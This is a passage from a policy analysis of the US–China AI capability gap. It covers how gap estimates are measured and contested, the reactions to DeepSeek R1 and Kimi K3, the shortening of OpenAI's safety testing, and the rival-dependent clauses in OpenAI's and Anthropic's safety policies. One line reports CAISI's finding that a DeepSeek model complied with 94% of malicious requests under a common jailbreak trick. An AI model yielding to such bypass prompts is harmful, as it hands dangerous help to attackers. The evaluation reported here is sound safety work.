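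Their estimate came from Chinese researchers, who told them that Chinese models were at least two or three years behind. They supported it with several kinds of evidence:

- In 2021 the press had been impressed by WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model with ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that determine a model's behavior) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But WuDao combined several models, which inflated the count, and a larger model is not better unless its developers also use more data and computing power.
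- The search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded demonstrations, and users later found that it stumbled on simple mathematics and translation.
- Of the Chinese models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones.
- Chinese developers faced stricter rules than American ones. A draft regulation from April 2023 would have made them verify the accuracy of their training data. One chief executive joked that Chinese models could not count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

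WuDao's published parameter count was accurate, but it created a false impression of a gap because readers took it for a measure of ability. Americans had similarly taken Sputnik as proof of a large Soviet missile force.

Toner and colleagues compared the fear of Chinese AI to the bomber and missile gaps, earlier cases in which Americans overestimated a rival. Tail numbers and satellite photographs settled whether those gaps existed, whereas the estimate that China was two or three years behind in AI rested largely on informed opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise.

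The calming argument also has a problem that better measurement would not solve. Saying that the United States can safely regulate AI because China is far behind accepts that the size of the gap matters. If the gap closes, the same reasoning suggests that regulation is no longer safe. Toner and colleagues did not rely entirely on the gap, since they also doubted that well-designed rules would slow American companies much and argued that the harms of unregulated AI would keep growing. They even allowed that Chinese AI might "turn a corner". But their claim about the size of the gap was the most memorable part of their case, and it soon went out of date.

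Other arguments for regulation depend less on the gap. *Regulate or Compete?* gives America's lead as one reason for safety rules, but adds that AI's risks seem large enough to justify rules even if they stifle innovation. Ding's Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), judged countries by how well they spread new technology through their economies, so one excellent Chinese model would not refute its conclusion that China was far from being a technological superpower.

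The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used the narrow gap to argue for rules. It observed that China had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up during that time. This argument is stronger because a closing gap supports it. It isn't conclusive, since many Chinese rules concern what a chatbot may say and are weak evidence of how burdensome testing for catastrophic risks would be. Catching up is also easier than leading, and Toner and colleagues had compared Chinese labs to a cyclist coasting behind the leaders.

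A wide gap does not reliably win the argument for regulation either. In 2024, when most Americans still thought China was well behind, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring developers to test powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he said he objected because it covered only the largest models, so the warning about China may not have mattered. In 2025, Trump treated a narrow gap as a reason for urgency. The next year, he cancelled the first version of an executive order on AI, saying that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

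### DeepSeek-R1 and the responses to it

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1. Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI. |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. |
| 23 January | Trump orders officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall about 17%. Trump calls R1 a "wake-up call". Altman promises to bring some releases forward. |
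| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini. |
| 11 April | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has cut its testing time. |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan. |

DeepSeek reported that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the widely quoted claim that R1 cost less than $6 million to train. That figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model it built R1 from, and covered only V3's final training run. It excluded earlier research and the price of the chips. DeepSeek had published the figure in December 2024, and share prices barely reacted. By late January, R1 was available in a free app that had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. The release of a product people could use seems to have changed the perceived gap more than the published numbers did, although R1 was also a better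 model than V3, which may explain part of the change.

Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value on 27 January, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) takes that fall as one of its two main cases. The fall was not a sign of racing, because investors sold the shares in the belief that cheaper training methods might reduce demand for chips, which would mean lower spending. Spending rose instead, but R1 probably had little to do with the budgets. Microsoft had already announced plans to spend about $80 billion on data centers that financial year. Alphabet, which owns Google, said in February that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, but companies don't draw up budgets of that size in two weeks. Stargate, announced the day after R1's release, was also too large to be a response to it. *Brief analysis of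 DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that some commentators suspected DeepSeek of timing R1 to undermine Stargate or Trump's inauguration.

Trump told House Republicans that R1 should be a wake-up call for American industry, which needed to focus on winning. In the same speech he called cheaper AI a good thing because companies could get the same results for less money. The remark influenced the tone of later arguments, but he issued no order with it, and he had already requested an Action Plan four days earlier.

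Altman praised R1, called the new competition "invigorating" and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is the clearest case of a developer saying that it would speed up because of a Chinese model. But the first release to follow, o3-mini, kept to a schedule Altman had announced before R1 appeared. On 17 January, three days before R1, he thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini for safety and said that the finished model would come out in about two weeks. It came out exactly two weeks later. R1 can't have shortened those safety tests, because they were complete before it appeared.

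Deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, is a more likely example. OpenAI released it on 2 February but did not publish the accompanying safety document until 25 February. OpenAI said it had run its safety tests before the launch, so the delay shows less openness but not necessarily less testing. Nobody outside the company knows whether R1 affected the date.

Biden's executive order on AI had required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, including on their safety tests. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks afterwards used R1 to justify the decision, saying it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung" American companies.

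OpenAI also cited DeepSeek in its lobbying after R1. In its March 2025 suggestions to the government for the Action Plan, it said DeepSeek showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. By Transformer's count, the submission mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests that ranged from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules. OpenAI had wanted several of these things before R1, but a narrower gap made them easier to present as urgent.

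The finished Action Plan described the United States as in a race for "global dominance". It called for less red tape, discouraged state regulation of AI, and told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's risk framework. It also supported research into understanding and controlling AI systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the plan set out actions for federal agencies and created no binding duties for developers. It therefore did not require any company to test less or more. Its main effect on safety was probably to make future requirements less likely. The administration had chosen that direction before investors noticed R1.

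The plan also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship, Communist Party talking points and security weaknesses, and to compare American and foreign systems. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025. The models trailed the best American models on almost every benchmark. One of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when tested with a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

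In this case, the government measured the gap because it feared a rival, so the fear came before the published measurement. A surprising product can cause both published gaps and racing to rise, so a correlation between them would not by itself show that publishing intensifies racing.

A few estimates of the gap appeared in 2025 without accompanying a product release. Two days after the market fell, Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. He thought its low costs were about in line with the general fall in the price of AI. The estimate was reassuring, and Amodei used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would slow its developers without requiring American companies to test less.

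In April 2025, Stanford's AI Index reported the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models' scores that Abiri uses to argue for regulation. No developer seems to have announced an earlier release because of it. This is only weak evidence that publishing a gap has less effect than a rival's product, because the index largely confirmed what people had already learned from R1.

### Shortened safety testing at OpenAI

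On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a successor to o1. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A person testing o3 called the new approach "reckless". When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, the independent testing group METR also said it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time.

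OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations faster. It said that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain part of the change, since running ten thousand test questions no longer takes months. It is a worse explanation for the complaints of outside testers, who were looking for problems that nobody had written a test for.

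This is much closer to evidence of cutting corners on safety than anything in the responses to R1, because the accusers had seen the tests. It is less clear whether China played any part. The Financial Times attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, all American. OpenAI had also shown o3 publicly in December 2024, a month before R1, and took four months to release it. If R1 had made OpenAI desperate to release its strongest model, it would probably have done so in February.

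OpenAI's employees had made similar complaints before R1 existed. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date, and that managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The launch took place the day before Google's annual developer conference. Pressure from a domestic rival was evidently enough to shorten testing when most people still thought China was far behind.

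R1 may still have added to the pressure. It was free to download and did some of what OpenAI charged for, and Altman had said publicly that it would affect OpenAI's release dates. But competition with Google had already cut a safety test to a week, so a Chinese rival could do little to shorten it further. In the 2013 model, too, a close domestic competitor can limit a leader's safety so tightly that news about a more distant foreign competitor has no further effect.

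### Is there a race with China?

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the idea of a US–China race almost entirely in the West, often among people who profit from it. In his view, the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. He makes the same case in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*.

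Transformer's article gives evidence that China was not racing the US to AGI. China's main AI strategy, AI+, is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious national project to build AGI would require. The developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* also denied that such a race was under way in 2025, but listed many Americans who said otherwise, including the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 had asked Congress for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

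The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, however, and a government can change its mind before it publishes a new strategy. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. There is fairly good evidence that Beijing had no crash program for AGI, but much less evidence about what Chinese companies would do with more computing power.

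People can think the competition is real without believing that China is sprinting toward AGI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and could shift the balance of power between countries. An essay in American Affairs calls China America's only peer competitor because only these two countries can gather enough talent, data, energy and computing power. On this view, China's intentions matter less than its abilities, since a capable Chinese model could strengthen the Chinese military even if its developers only wanted to sell software.

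The disagreement matters for publication because a gap measures ability, not intention. When R1 showed that a Chinese company could follow the American frontier closely, many Americans immediately concluded that the Chinese government was trying to overtake it, which R1 had not shown. An estimate such as CAISI's in 2026, which put Chinese models eight months behind, can correct a mistake about ability without changing that conclusion.

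Talk of a race may have affected safety in China as well. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one secondhand remark, and it doesn't show that any Chinese developer tested less. The line he objected to was also a declaration of intent and contained no estimate of the gap.

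## Conflicting published gaps in 2026

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI differed in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March and that the gap had "effectively closed". Less than three weeks after the survey appeared, CAISI published its estimate of eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, but only in cybersecurity.

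| Publisher | Date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, on an index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| Stanford HAI | April 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, by users' votes | 2.7% |
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, in five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Data from January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, on the same index | 4 months on average |
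| AISI | July 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 and leading American models, on cyber tasks | "Significantly below"; no figure in months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | 5 October 2026 | Best Chinese and American models, on the benchmark LiveBench | 3% |

The publishers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. AISI now measures a shorter lag than the six to ten months it found through most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% in October. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one.

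The published gaps differ partly because the publishers compared different models, but they also differ for the same model. DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro about two months behind, although DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months when it released the model, according to The Cipher Brief (2026). AISI found that V4 Pro was five months behind on short cyber tasks and more than seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company's network. CAISI estimated an overall gap of eight months.

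### What 2.7% means

Stanford HAI took its percentage from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, which is 2.7% of 1,464.

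On a chess-style scale, the chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model depends only on the difference in ratings:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556.

People would therefore choose the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap doesn't measure how often people prefer one model, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6%, but voters would still prefer the American model 56% of the time.

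The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had collapsed to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures come from other benchmarks and are in different units, so this comparison greatly exaggerates the change. Arena's own ratings allow a fairer comparison, though between closed and open-weight models rather than countries. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points, so voters would have preferred the closed model about 73% of the time. By March 2026 the lead had fallen to 49 points, and voters would have preferred the closed model about 57% of the time.

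A model that people prefer 56% of the time isn't much better at whatever those people asked for, so "effectively closed" is a defensible description of the Arena result. But that result is weak evidence about harder work. CAISI's scale also resembles chess ratings, with each extra 200 points tripling the odds that a model solves a task. CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, V4 Pro would succeed only about 7% of the time.

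Companies can also raise their Arena ratings without making their models much better overall. Singh and colleagues argued in a 2025 analysis, cited by Stanford HAI, that developers can test different versions of a model before one appears in the public ranking, and that training on Arena data raises a model's results there.

The 3% gap reported in October compares scores on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 83.4. The percentage gap on such a test has to shrink as both scores approach 100. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's did about 14% worse by that measure. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and Robert Lea, the analyst who calculated the 3%, cautioned that such rankings shift.

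### How a score becomes a number of months

To express a lag in months, researchers score American and Chinese models on the same tests, find when an American model first reached the best Chinese score, and count the months since then. On Epoch AI's index, for example, no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the lag had reached 14 months.

A lag calculated this way grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops suddenly. Since 2023 it has ranged from four to 14 months. A researcher who publishes the week after a major Chinese release will therefore report a much smaller gap than one who publishes the week before, even if both countries are improving steadily.

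Scores rarely match exactly, so researchers also have to decide what counts as catching up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That put it above one American model, GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025), but below another, Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Its lag can reasonably be described as more than eight months, measured from GPT-5, or five months, measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

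Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models depends on a lenient rule. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is better. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag becomes six months. Another calculation gives about seven months, since the average score gap was 8 points and Epoch AI says the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year.

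That calculation also shows how the lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. If the frontier started to rise by 28 points a year and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would fall from seven months to about three and a half. A leader deciding whether it has time for a two-month safety test needs to know the lag, while an official worried about what Chinese models can do needs to know the gap in ability.

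### Public tests, private tests and open weights

CAISI's estimate is longer than most of the others partly because of the tests it chose. These are some of its results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 79% | 46% |
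| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity, made by CAISI) | 71% | 32% |

On the mathematics result alone, China appears to have caught up, but the results on the two private tests suggest a large gap. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and thinks a plausible reason is that their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. If so, the private tests better indicate how a model will perform on new problems.

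But some of the difference may arise because the two best models have little room to differ on a test where both score above 90%. On GPQA-Diamond the gap was only six points, but V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes as GPT-5.5. The public FrontierScience test is the best evidence against this explanation, since both models had plenty of room to improve and the gap was still only five points. V4 Pro may be better at science than at programming and hacking. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, and an evaluator who gave most of the weight to cybersecurity would have found a larger gap.

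The Decoder suggests that CAISI, a government agency, probably has a political agenda, but offers no evidence that CAISI manipulated the result. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. A political motive could still affect which findings an agency emphasizes, or whether it publishes at all.

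The size of the gap also depends on whether the comparison is between countries or between open and closed models. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people often use one gap as a substitute for the other. Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, but Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by only three months over nearly the same period. American companies made some of the best open models in those years, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which probably explains part of the difference. The choice matters less in the Arena data. Dola-Seed is closed, and the best open-weight Chinese model scored ten points lower, so using it would have raised Stanford HAI's gap from 2.7% to 3.4%.

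AISI measured the gap between open and closed models to learn how long companies have to strengthen their defenses before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities without safeguards. A developer's nationality is irrelevant for that purpose. Clark (2026), a cofounder of Anthropic, whose models are closed, reported the finding in *Import AI 465* under the joking line "The cyber-eschaton cometh".

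### Unreleased models

All these estimates cover models that outsiders can test, but a race to build the most powerful AI would depend on the models inside the companies. Epoch AI warns that leading American developers don't always release their best systems, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figures may understate the gap. Carlos Perez, a security specialist at TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs non-public models, and that the true gap could be smaller or larger.

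The effect depends on how long each side waits between finishing a model and releasing it:

internal lag = published lag + American delay − Chinese delay.

Suppose the published lag is eight months, and American companies hold a finished model for three months before release while Chinese companies hold one for a month. The lag between finished models is then ten months. If the American companies spent two more months on safety tests and nothing else changed, the published lag would fall to six months. A politician could then cite the smaller number as a reason to test less.

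### Kimi K3, from release to policy

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Within a week, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, another Chinese developer with a new model that month. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow that he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

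The joint British and American assessment came out the next day. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. But K3 completed the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could already attack a small, poorly defended business if someone gave it initial access.

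UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark and switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' maximum ability. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much more help an ordinary hacker would get from K3 than from the public version of an American model.

Others quickly turned the assessment into broader claims. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, posted that it showed K3 was behind America's leading models and that the United States still led in frontier AI. In an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a fellow there, said the assessment had concluded that K3 was probably closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. Its text gives no number of months. McGuire may have estimated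 one from its chart of cyber abilities since early 2025. Both countries' trend lines are rising on that chart, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

ABC News reported that by mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth place in the Artificial Analysis ranking because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released better models. The initial fear that the gap was down to weeks had depended partly on when Moonshot released K3.

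The policy response was mostly about trade and security. The White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and had illicitly obtained data from leading American labs. The second accusation refers to distillation, which means training a model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it theft of intellectual property. The administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, wrote to the government opposing "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which they said would let China dominate the field. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive said it had never advocated a ban on such models. In early October, The Straits Times still described bans on Chinese models as a possibility.

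These measures would restrict chips, data or Chinese products, and none would make an American developer test its own models less. David Sacks came closest to linking K3 to safety when he used its ranking to argue against government approval of new models. A few weeks later, Ro Khanna drew the opposite lesson from a narrow gap. K3 is good evidence that a sudden change in the perceived gap gets Washington's attention, but nobody seems to have shown that it led a company to lower its safety level.

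### Who uses which number

The Trump administration has cited both the American lead in AI and the threat of losing it. In July Lutnick presented the lead as an achievement. In September, according to ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026), Trump refused to slow AI development for fear that China would overtake the United States. These positions are compatible, since a leader can worry about losing its lead, but together they imply that no gap, whatever its size, would count as a reason to slow down.

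People draw opposite conclusions from similar gaps in the argument over chip exports. Lea thinks China's progress casts doubt on the usefulness of American export controls, because Chinese researchers have learned to get good results from domestic hardware. Jensen Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" supports his request to sell more chips there. McGuire puts the gap at six to eight months and says China keeps up by using American chips and copying American models, so he wants to cut it off from American computing power. Anthropic also favors tighter controls.

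This disagreement is about what causes the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 on smuggled chips, its success is a reason to enforce the controls better. If DeepSeek built V4.1 Flash mainly with Chinese hardware and expertise, the controls may be failing. Measuring the models' capabilities can't settle which is true.

Chinese state media have favored small estimates of the gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) opened with Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3%, which it called the lowest on record. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, or about one generation of models. Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, gave similar prominence to Stanford HAI's result in *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Publications outside China did much the same. Business Today,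 an Indian magazine, wrote that the gap, which American policymakers had once counted on as a "strategic buffer", had effectively closed.

DeepSeek's admission that it was three to six months behind is harder to explain as self-promotion. Admitting a larger lag than its own test results imply could drive away customers, so the statement is probably sincere. DeepSeek might also have hoped to seem less threatening to American officials who were considering restrictions, but there is no direct evidence of that.

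The Cipher Brief used DeepSeek's figure to argue that the American lead has almost no military value, because armed forces need years to put new AI to use. On that view, knowing the exact lead in months would do little to help defense officials predict which country's army will benefit first.

### Disagreement in a race

Publication can leave two competitors who trust different figures worse off than if both believed the same one, whichever it was. The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues can be extended to show this. Suppose full precautions take twelve months, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is really eight months ahead. If both sides know this, the leader takes full precautions and still wins, so there is no risk of disaster.

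Now suppose the laggard has read that the gap is almost zero. It expects the leader to take almost no precautions, so it takes none itself. The leader trusts the eight-month estimate, assumes the laggard does too, and still spends twelve months on precautions. The laggard then finishes four months earlier with an unsafe system, and disaster is certain even though the leader's estimate was accurate. A leader that knew what the laggard believed could still win, but only by spending less than eight months on precautions, which would leave a risk of at least one in three.

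Real developers are less likely to be so badly misinformed, since they can test released models themselves, and DeepSeek evidently did not believe it had caught up. The confusion probably affects public arguments about regulation more than it affects how long laboratories choose to test.

Defenders of publication can also reply that competing measurements still rule out extreme beliefs. None of the main estimates puts China ahead overall, and none from 2026 puts it years behind. Even the nine months Tom's Hardware suggested in November is far less than the two or three years Chinese researchers estimated in 2023. Most of the estimates in months fall between four and eight, so they are closer to each other than the headlines suggest. The figures that seem to show near-equality are percentages on scales where a small percentage gap can reflect a large difference.

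This reply is a persuasive argument against both panic and complacency. Someone who thought in July that China was about to take the lead had good reason to reconsider after the joint assessment, at least about cybersecurity. But a company or regulator usually faces a narrower question, such as whether there is time for another three months of testing. Three months is three quarters of a four-month lead but less than half of an eight-month one, and the estimates published in 2026 support either figure.

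## Safety rules that depend on a rival's position, 2025–2026

Companies rarely explain how rivals affect the amount of testing they do. OpenAI and Anthropic are partial exceptions, because both have written down conditions under which a competitor would lead them to change their precautions. The head of the American military has also described in writing how he weighs speed against safety. None of them cites a published estimate of the gap between the United States and China, so the effect of such an estimate depends on how it would fit their rules.

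### When a rival takes fewer precautions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing its models for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI rates an ability High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI won't release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

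OpenAI may weaken these safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The reasoning is that OpenAI's precautions prevent less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it can then make the change only if:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
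- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The statement alone sounds looser than the rule, because OpenAI listed the conditions immediately after it.

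The other developer can be in any country, and how far behind it is doesn't matter. A Chinese model eight months behind the frontier would count if it were dangerous enough and poorly protected, but catching up in mathematics alone would not be enough. The British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 is more relevant than a gap in months because it covered both hacking ability and safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But OpenAI's High level requires a model to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or to automate finding and exploiting important software flaws. K3 probably did not reach that level, since it completed only one of ten simulated attacks on a poorly defended network.

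A published gap could still help predict when the exception will become relevant. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as AISI estimated in July, one that matches Astra could appear between January and April 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so OpenAI could do very little and still be more protective than that model's developer. The main limit would then be the condition about overall risk. OpenAI could argue that one more hacking tool adds little danger when a free one exists, though the argument would be weaker if its own model were easier to use or reached many more people.

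OpenAI's reasoning resembles the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model in which the loser's technology is dangerous too, so each competitor takes fewer precautions. OpenAI's rule limits how far safeguards can fall, because two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other's. A single careless developer could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

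OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on these decisions. Executives can reject its recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. The group also considers other companies' dangerous models, and the safeguards on them, when it reviews an ordinary release. The three conditions don't apply to that review, so a careless rival might influence a decision without OpenAI announcing a change to its requirements.

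OpenAI does not appear to have used the exception so far. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after Astra neared the Critical level, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI was adding this computationally demanding precaution a month after Kimi K3 had made China seem close behind.

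### When a company believes it is ahead

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. From 2023 it committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic could at first relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could also do so if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections.

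In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer stops to add safeguards and others don't, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, mainly when it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Williams and Freund call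 this a very high bar, so the promise has probably not applied to any model yet.

Under this rule, safety depends directly on whether Anthropic *believes* it is ahead. Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant, and it names no index or outside judge. It admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether the promise applies.

Anthropic compares itself with other developers in any country, so a published national gap could end a delay more easily than it could start one. If Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of every Chinese developer, a report of the eight-month gap would not oblige Anthropic to delay, because OpenAI would still be close. But if Anthropic were eight months ahead of everyone and had delayed a model, a report that a Chinese company was only one month behind could release Anthropic from its promise.

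Anthropic has also promised to match its competitors' protections, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every developer with a highly capable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. Such evidence would then raise Anthropic's own safety level. But this duty would lapse if even one developer with such a model, Chinese or American, were careless. If Anthropic also lacked a clear lead, it would have no specific duty to delay, though Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

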